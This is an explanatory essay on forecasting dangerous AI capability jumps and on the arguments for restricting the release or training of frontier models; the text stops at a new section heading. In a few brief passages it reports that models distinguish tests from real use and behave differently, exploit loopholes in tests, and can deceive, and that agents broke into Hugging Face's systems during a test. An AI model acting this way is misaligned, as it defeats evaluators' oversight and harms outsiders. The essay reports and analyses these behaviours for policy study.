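# Predicting danger from jumps in AI capability, and the case for restricting the release of more capable models

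## What a capability jump is and how a release can be restricted

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models that write text and program code, answer questions and operate computers. The most capable models at any given time are called *frontier models*, and every few months a company produces a better one. A *capability jump* is an improvement from one model to the next that is larger than the earlier trend predicted. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a pathogen. Since 2019, developers, governments and campaigners have argued, often soon after an apparent jump, that a new model has such a capability and that its developer should not release it freely. Critics have replied that the danger was small or that the restriction had drawbacks.

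Decisions about restricting a release come before most of the evidence, because nobody can observe how the public uses a model it doesn't have. The case for a restriction is therefore always partly a prediction, and it matters exactly what that prediction claims and how anyone could later tell whether it came true.

### How developers train and test a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how strongly the units of an artificial neural network affect one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. For a language model, these errors are mostly wrong guesses at the next word. Pretraining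 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A person can judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, and deploys the system inside or outside the company.

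Developers don't specify how good a model should be at hacking when they train it. Training rewards correct guesses and successful answers, and the model tends to acquire whatever abilities help with those, whether or not developers want them. Developers cannot always predict these abilities, so a company that wants to know whether its new model can break into a network has to test it on one.

Test results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or extra training. A poor result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers stopped too early. Abilities also grow after the test, because the same weights do more when someone gives the model more computing time per question or better software for planning and using tools. High scores on standard test questions, however, often overstate how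 useful a model is in real work. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently with users than they did in testing.

### The options, from no training to open weights

Release is not a yes-or-no matter. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from a system whose existence the developer may keep secret to one whose every component anyone can download. Later disputes have added an option beyond the closed end, which is not to train the next model at all. From the most restrictive to the least, a developer can choose among these:

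| Option | What it limits | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | The existence of a more capable model | Yes, though the lost time does not come back |
| Internal use only | Everyone outside the company | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Restricted access | Everyone except selected organisations or vetted users | Yes; the developer can close accounts |
| Staged release | Users or versions, for a time | Yes, until a step makes the weights public |
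| General release with safeguards | Harmful uses, but not who the users are | Partly; the developer can withdraw the model but not its past outputs |
| Open weights | Very little | No |

Only a halt in training limits what a model can do inside the company that made it. This matters more as models become more capable, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the growing risk of internal work as a reason for pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for pacing and against a full stop, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

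Restricting a model to internal use keeps it away from outsiders who might misuse it, but its weights could still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

In both restricted access and general release, the weights usually stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for suspicious activity, cap usage, change the filters and close accounts. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to work by Shevlane. Vetting users works badly without structured access. Solaiman points out that users who receive the model files can pass them on, and that even users of a hosted model can share a password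 or a screen.

In a staged release, the developer gives access to more users over time, or moves from weaker versions to stronger ones, with a review between steps. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), this allows problems to be found while few people depend on the system, and the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. The time between steps is useful only for what the developer learns during it, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. That time can also be cut short by a leak. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

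After a general release, developers rely on *safeguards* (refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks) to pick out harmful requests. A developer can quickly switch off a hosted model but cannot recall what users have already obtained from it, such as malicious code or a large collection of answers that a rival has used to train its own model.

Once a developer releases an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can take it back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined ones can still find the files if anybody has saved them. Anyone with a copy can train away the refusals, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. An open-weight model need not be fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes releases that withhold some components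 from those that also include the source code and training data. The weights matter most for misuse. Researchers who could never afford to train such a model also want them, and users who have them can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

### Four claims in a prediction of danger

"This model is too dangerous to release" sounds like one statement. It contains four:

1. Ability: the model will be able to do a certain thing by a certain date.
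2. Sufficiency: that ability is enough to cause the harm.
3. Use: someone will use the model in that way, or the model will act in that way itself.
4. Defences: whatever stands between the act and the harm will fail.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Laboratory tests provide evidence about ability. Sufficiency is harder to show, because a model can answer every question about a pathogen correctly and still add nothing to what a search engine offers. The relevant measure is *uplift*, how much better people do the harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The claim about use concerns motives and money when the danger is a human attacker. If the danger is the model's own conduct, no attacker is needed, and limiting access to vetted users protects much less. Defences depend mostly on third parties, such as software companies that issue fixes or DNA suppliers that screen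 orders.

Suppose a forecaster predicts in January that by December some model will find unknown *vulnerabilities* (weaknesses) in the booking software that a country's hospitals share, and will write working *exploits* (methods of taking advantage of them). The forecaster also predicts that criminals will use the model to shut the hospitals down. Such a model appears in October, and a gang gets hold of it and attacks. But the software's maker had already run the same model over its own code in the first week and sent out repairs, and the few hospitals that had not installed them restore their records from offline copies the same afternoon. The forecaster was right about the model's ability and the attack, but wrong about the defences, which kept the hospitals open.

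The arithmetic is simple. The chance of harm by a given route is the chance that the ability arrives, multiplied by the chance of each later claim given that the ones before it hold:

P(harm) = P(ability) × P(sufficiency | ability) × P(use | ability, sufficiency) × P(defences fail | all of these)

With made-up values of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, the product is 3.6%, so someone can be almost certain that a jump is coming and still think the harm unlikely. Even people who accept all four numbers may find a 3.6% chance intolerable if the harm is an epidemic. That figure also covers only one route, and an attacker who tries many hospitals needs only one to be badly defended.

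### Scoring a prediction about a model that nobody released

An ordinary forecast is easy to score. One common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The prediction "if the developer releases this model, it will cause harm" cannot be scored this way if the developer withholds the model, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Forecasting contests usually cancel such questions.

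A restriction that works also removes the evidence that it was needed. If it completely prevents a model from doing harm in the outside world, we are certain to see no harm whether the model was dangerous or harmless. The absence of harm therefore supports neither the developer who thinks the restriction prevented harm nor the critic who thinks there was never anything to fear. The predictions that do get scored are not a fair sample either. Developers tend to release the models they judge safe enough, so a clean record among those is weak evidence about the ones they kept back.

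Part of the prediction can still be tested if a model is not released. Testers can measure the model's ability, and a private trial with volunteers can measure uplift. The evidence about use and defences is missing, though some comparisons recover a little of it.

The best test of a warning about a model is probably a rival's release of a similar model. If no harm follows, the original warning looks weaker, provided that the rival's model is as good at the task in question and its safeguards are no stronger. If they are stronger, they may be what prevented the harm. Such a comparison is often possible fairly soon. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus document on research priorities drawn up in Singapore, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, and users can remove the safeguards from those models.

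If a developer withholds a model and later releases it, there is no question of whether the released model is similar enough to the withheld one, but the timing still matters. By then, defenders have had months to make repairs and the developer has had months to improve the filters. A release in month nine that passes without serious harm therefore doesn't show that an earlier release would have been safe. If the delay was meant to let defenders prepare, its supporters also predicted this outcome, so both sides will cite it as evidence.

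Harm recorded in the meantime is another kind of evidence. It can come from selected users, leaked copies, the developer's own tests or weaker models already on the market. Attacks with weaker models support the claim that people will use a stronger one in the same way, but they can also mean that the stronger one would add less danger. A lack of recorded harm is only weak evidence that the models caused none, because victims do not always report an attack or know which tools the attacker used.

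Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence for policy should include prediction and analysis as well as observed harm, using methods such as case comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. That seems right, because if only observed harm counted, every successful restriction would look like a mistake. But a forecaster could then treat harm as proof of danger and the absence of harm as proof that the restriction worked, so that no outcome would count against the prediction. Forecasters can avoid this by stating beforehand what harm they expect, by when, and which rival developer's release would count as a test.

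### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

A developer with a finished model cannot wait for such comparisons, and many have written rules in advance. Their safety frameworks rest largely on if-then commitments, under which a company must apply stronger safeguards or delay if tests show that a model has reached a *capability threshold*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In hacking, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and writing working exploits for them with no human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on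 a model named Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. The thresholds mainly describe what a model can do, presumably because a company can test that before release. Companies consider use and defences once a model has reached a threshold, when they judge whether the safeguards suffice. It is doubtful how firmly these rules bind companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marked 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" to keep their freedom on large decisions such as pausing development. Companies can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level,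 according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and in February 2026 it substantially revised the policy.

### The main cases by date

- 2019, GPT-2: OpenAI releases a text-writing model in four sizes over nine months.
- 2023, the pause letter: signatories ask laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 2025, precautionary biology safeguards: several developers add protections to new models after tests fail to rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons.
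- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview: Anthropic gives a new model only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability.
- June to December 2026, delayed releases: companies and governments delay or limit a run of new models, and on 30 November Anthropic pauses general release of its most advanced ones, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

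## The arguments for and against restricting release

Limits on release govern who may use a finished model, while limits on development govern whether, or how fast, a company may build the next one. People who call for "slowing AI" do not always say which they want. The arguments overlap, but someone can consistently support one kind of limit and oppose the other. Most of the long-standing arguments are about release.

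### Time for defenders

An attacker who finds a vulnerability needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, which usually takes longer. If everyone gets a better model on the same day, both sides speed up and the attacker still tends to finish first. Defenders should therefore get the model before the public does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has applied similar reasoning to development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that companies may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities.

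*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the software case as a game. A laboratory first decides who gets its model and when. A defender and an attacker then race over a set of vulnerabilities, each taking one step per round, with a chance of success that depends on which model they have. The attacker can also study a released patch to find the flaw it fixes, which used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. In this game, defenders gain when they get the new model before attackers do. They gain nothing, and can lose, when both sides get it at once. Withholding it from everyone doesn't help them either, because both sides keep using the previous generation. Mozilla had such a head start in 2026, when it used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

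Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models in place of experts to estimate the success rates, so the size of the benefit is little better than a guess. The claim that there is a benefit is more credible, provided that attackers stay a generation behind in the meantime.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, questions that proviso. Withholding a model delays only those who can't get something as good another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software has few such options. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for strong attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders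 would still have no substitute, so the restriction would have delayed defenders more. But a restriction does stop amateur attackers, who have almost no other way to get a comparable model. The rates are assumptions, and each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to open weights with few safeguards, comes out best under some of them.

Early access helps only if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before strong attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of that is:

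μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If λ is 0.95 and defenders need three months on average (μ = 4, an invented value), a three-month window succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month window succeeds 74% of the time.

### An invented example of delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model immediately would cause $10bn of expected harm. Each month of delay lets defenders with early access remove 20% of the remaining expected harm, but also forgoes $1bn in benefits. A delay of n months therefore avoids $10bn × (1 − 0.8^n) of expected harm.

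| Months of delay | Harm avoided in the last month | Total avoided | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $1bn | $1.0bn |
| 2 | $1.6bn | $3.6bn | $2bn | $1.6bn |
| 3 | $1.3bn | $4.9bn | $3bn | $1.9bn |
| 4 | $1.0bn | $5.9bn | $4bn | $1.9bn |
| 5 | $0.8bn | $6.7bn | $5bn | $1.7bn |

Three months avoid $4.9bn and cost $3bn. From the fifth month on, waiting costs more than it saves.

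If a rival releases an equally capable model after one month, 80% of the exposure still remains, so $8bn of harm follows whatever the first developer does. The same three-month restriction then avoids only $2bn of harm and still costs $3bn. Critics of restriction rely heavily on this case. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

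But even in this case the first month of waiting was worthwhile, since it avoided $2bn of harm and cost $1bn. The loss came from continuing to wait after the rival's release. A developer that waits three months or until a rival releases, whichever comes first, does $1bn more good than harm here. If it has to fix the length of the wait in advance, waiting three months does more good than harm on average as long as the chance of that early rival release is below about 65%. The $3bn is also too high an estimate of the cost to the public, which can use the rival's model from the second month.

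The first month of delay is worthwhile if the expected harm multiplied by the repair rate exceeds the monthly cost. In this example, no delay is worthwhile if the repair rate is below 10%, and it may well be that low if the developer keeps the model from defenders too. If the harm were $100bn instead of $10bn, a delay of fourteen months would be worthwhile.

The harm from each month of restriction is probably the hardest number to estimate. Restriction holds back research and ordinary work, and it also weakens defence, because a model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can find it for the owner too. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions cut off the public to stop a few bad actors, and they name schools, hospitals and small government agencies as already badly defended. Supporters of restriction can answer that a hospital rarely repairs its own software and benefits when its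 suppliers have the model. That answer doesn't cover volunteers who maintain software, who would need to be on the list of early users themselves.

A company would do this calculation differently. Commey writes the company's objective as profit minus the share of the harm it bears itself. If it loses sales during a delay but bears little of the harm, it will tend to release too early, which is a reason to involve governments.

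### Weak tests, open weights and severe harm

Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. If developers also cannot fully undo a release, it seems to follow that they should first show a model is safe, and not rely on a lack of evidence of danger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants compulsory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block any model that posed unacceptable risks.

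Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that tests before release are a poor guide to risk. One of their examples is a hospital program for detecting sepsis, which looked accurate in its maker's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. If testers cannot identify the risks in advance, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, governments should instead focus on limiting and repairing damage. They have a point, because a standard that no test can meet would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. Weak tests still justify a margin of safety, though, and it should be wider where the harm would be severe or the release could not be undone.

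Open weights are the clearest case for a wide safety margin, because nobody can recall them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore opposes judging a new open-weight model only by how little it adds to the last one. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agree that open release is irreversible but also describe its benefits. Businesses can adapt the model to their own needs, and no single company decides what it may do. These benefits are permanent too, because the weights stay available. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that scientists ran on them.

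The argument from severity is that even an unlikely catastrophe can carry a large expected loss. A 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10bn, as much as ten months of delay would cost in the example above. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control would leave no later chance to learn from the mistake. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore argues that regulators have to assess such risks in advance.

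Almost any activity could lead to some imaginable catastrophe, so the value of a restriction depends on how much it lowers the probability. If eliminating a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is worth $10bn, withholding one model is worth $1bn if it lowers that chance to 0.09%. People can also die because benefits are delayed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still argues for going more slowly.

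### Marginal risk

A restriction can prevent only the harm that a model would add. If a model mostly repeats what existing models, software and websites already offer, keeping it back achieves little. This added harm is the *marginal risk*, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it, adapted from computer security. They worked through two cases as they stood in February 2024:

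| Step | Searching for software vulnerabilities | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, with which resources | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already use automated search tools | Photo editing and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
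| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, the same search tools | Platforms remove known images, but little prevents their creation |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known successful malicious use of open models | Many real incidents; users can tune a model to depict one person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Models help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Models run on a phone, so recall is not feasible; action against specially tuned versions is |
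| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance does not shift much | Misuse can move to small or encrypted platforms |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The method makes it hard to conclude that a model is dangerous just because it can explain something harmful. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models increased the risk.

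These results go out of date, however. The low rating for vulnerability search was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. According to Landolt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute had found by 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Assessors need to repeat steps 4 to 6 for a model like that. Marginal risk is also a weaker argument against restricting a frontier model after a real jump, since by definition no earlier model can do the same things. It applies better to models that catch up later.

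A bigger problem is the choice of baseline. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. Each release looks minor compared with the last, but after 15 releases the risk has more than doubled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that companies also choose different baselines. To find out what withholding one model would change, a developer has to compare it with what is available today. A government that wants to know whether the total risk is tolerable needs a fixed baseline, such as the world before these models existed. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

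### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than asking for better evidence. They argue that society should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and not on keeping powerful models in few hands, which they call nonproliferation. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling.
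2. Restrictions must therefore become harsher every year to have the same effect.
3. If one fails, through a leak or a cheaper way of training, everyone who relied on it is exposed at once.
4. Defences closer to the harm work whichever model the attacker used.
5. Governments should therefore invest in those defences first.

For biology, that means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For software, it means rewarding people who report flaws, automating tests and making repairs faster. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has been through something similar with programs that feed software random inputs, which have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, and they became standard tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes were painful, and recall 15-year-olds bringing down leading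 shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

The fourth step is the strongest, and few supporters of restriction would dispute it, but the defences mostly don't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They also concede that restricting access might help in the short run, which narrows the disagreement a good deal. A few months' restriction can help if people use the time to build the defences.

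*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. But the essay agrees with proponents of the "normal technology" view that slowing defensive uses would be a mistake, because adversaries would keep improving their attacks. So rejecting that view does not require supporting restrictions on release.

### Concentrated power and self-interest

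If a company chooses who gets a model early, and a government can veto its release, both gain power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on one model, a single weakness affects them all, as happened when worms spread across Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s. Under restricted release, few outsiders would have the deep access that safety research needs.

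A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which federal agencies can examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group sympathetic to market-led development, objects to national security agencies reviewing communication technology in advance. It notes that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Kapoor and Narayanan give the same example and add that encryption later made online banking possible. They ask supporters of restriction to specify how far they would go, including whether they would ban open weights or require a licence for every release.

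In response, Amodei proposes confining the government's power to his four areas of risk and protecting companies against arbitrary or politically biased decisions. But he also writes that much tougher rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material, the kind of escalation his critics expect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects disputed judgements under any procedure, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he still prefers a flawed government veto to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Unrestricted release would still leave some power concentrated. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues doubt that open models would do much to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated.

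Some critics also suspect that companies issue warnings because they are good for business. A company that calls its model too dangerous is advertising how capable it is, and strict rules may keep out smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations when Amodei published his June proposals. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to the marketing accusation, noting that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, only two months after announcing Mythos Preview. One would expect the same sequence from a publicity campaign or from a company that used the two months to build safeguards, so it cannot show whether the warning was marketing.

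Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but observes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each AI company, as banking supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. Without such a law, Karpf argues, evaluators who make a fraction of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there.

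A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't share it, but it doesn't show that a warning is false. Karpf and the Internet Governance Project agree about Anthropic's influence but favor nearly opposite responses. Karpf wants governments to regulate companies more aggressively and doesn't conclude that they should release whatever they like, whereas the Internet Governance Project distrusts the government's involvement.

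### Restricting development

ControlAI, a campaign group, argues that limits on deployment don't address the main danger. If developers lose control of a very powerful model, it can do damage from inside the company before any release. A race between countries is also dangerous, because the country that is behind has reason to cut corners on safety, or even to attack before its rival gains a decisive lead. ControlAI therefore wants governments to restrict the development of such systems worldwide.

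Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so the speed of development matters less. Events in 2026 count against a strong form of that view, especially the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during a test. The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, though not that a model could escape all human control.

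It was also one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that a slowdown is useful only if researchers can make use of the time. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day could not deceive or act independently in any serious way. Current models can, so researchers can study the problem directly, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. But more capable models will always be more informative, so the same reasoning could justify postponing a slowdown each year. Amodei has to answer that researchers can already learn enough from today's models, and that the next ones may be too dangerous to learn from.

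Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. By November he also wanted governments to be able to block training and internal use, which brought him closer to ControlAI's position. He rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

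Lifland disagrees mainly about how long safety will take. He expects that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would have to end before the work was done. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refuses, the group thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without falling behind. One of Amodei's proposals would bar companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate comes from its own model and is very uncertain, but even a delay three times as long would be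 well short of "many years". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares pacing to driving slightly more slowly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop the car.

The Internet Governance Project rejects the premise that self-improving software will become an all-powerful system. It also thinks a pause would be unworkable, because every country and company would gain by continuing while the others stopped, and nobody could force a large state to comply. It adds that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In a post that Quartz reported on in June 2026, the company argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It still wants the world to have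 the option of a pause, and it promised that its research arm would help build the systems needed for a credible one.

The AI Futures Project replies that even a purely American slowdown would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The size of this effect is unclear, and it would be smaller the more China relied on its own research.

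Even a pause that everyone obeyed might lose part of its effect afterwards. Companies could stockpile training data and find more efficient methods while they waited, then catch up quickly. Hypothetically, a six-month pause followed by a year of progress at 1.25 times the usual speed would leave a delay of only three months, which would be useful only if researchers or defenders made use of the time. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both effects and treats a complete pause as a stopgap, to be replaced by lasting limits. One option would have companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Such limits would restrain the catch-up, but they need inspectors inside the companies.

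## Predicting capability from trends and measuring a jump

Early access for defenders, outside tests and limits on training all take months to arrange, so they come late if nobody starts until a dangerous model exists. Developers and regulators therefore want to predict what the next model will be able to do before anyone trains it. The easiest way is to extend a trend from earlier models, which works very well for a model's average error but much less well for particular skills, such as writing exploits.

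### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 forecast

During pretraining, the developer tracks the model's average error in guessing the next word, a measure called the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed that the loss falls along a smooth curve as a developer adds computing power, data or weights. Researchers now usually write the curve as a power law plus a constant:

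L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used for training, and researchers estimate a, b and L∞ from smaller models. L∞ is the error that no amount of computing removes, since nobody can always guess the next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues left L∞ out and found a b of about 0.05 for computing power, which means each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

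A developer can fit this curve to a few small training runs and predict the loss of a far larger model. But the loss is an average over every kind of text. Only a tiny share of the training data involves exploits, so a model could become good at writing them while the average barely changed. The curve also describes only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from later reinforcement learning and software tools.

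The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's attempt to predict the model's skill as well as its loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It then used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. The researchers sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and assumed that, within each group, the average of −log(pass rate) would shrink as a power of C. They registered their predictions before training finished. The forecast was very accurate for the group whose results OpenAI published and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

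OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, presumably because small models almost never solved them and forecasters cannot extrapolate from a pass rate near zero. This seriously limits the method's use for predicting danger, since the dangerous capabilities people worry about are mostly ones that earlier models lack. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. When researchers asked models whether somebody had been right to take a bet, larger models' answers had increasingly depended on whether the bet won rather than on the odds. Extrapolating from that trend, a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did far better.

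### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models' results. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong across a wide range of sizes, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

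Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the models. If a task requires n correct steps, errors are independent, and the chance of getting each step right is p, then the chance of completing the task is p^n.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
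| 0.80 | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 35% | below 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

If a test counts only fully completed hundred-step tasks, the success rate stays near zero while accuracy per step climbs from 0.80 to 0.95, then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. With a larger set of test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two marking rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The group also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough marking rule.

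This is a good argument for tracking partial credit, which can give months of extra warning. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual gains. But all-or-nothing marking is right for many harms. An attacker who can complete only nine steps of a ten-step network intrusion still fails. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's point that any steady progress looks like a leap if the test has a high enough bar. Scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench, for instance, rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, with many stages in between. Mowshowitz agrees but replies that sometimes the tasks above the bar are the ones that matter, and then the practical effect really is sudden.

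How suddenly a model becomes dangerous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can retry quietly and check the result has a 68% chance of at least one success in ten attempts with the 11% model in the table. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, the same attacker needs something more like the 90% model. Even with a perfect forecast of accuracy per step, a forecaster trying to predict when a model will become dangerous would also need to know how many steps the attack takes, whether the attacker can retry after a failure, and how often the model catches its own mistakes. Catching mistakes makes real tasks easier than p^n implies.

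### Combining benchmarks and measuring task length

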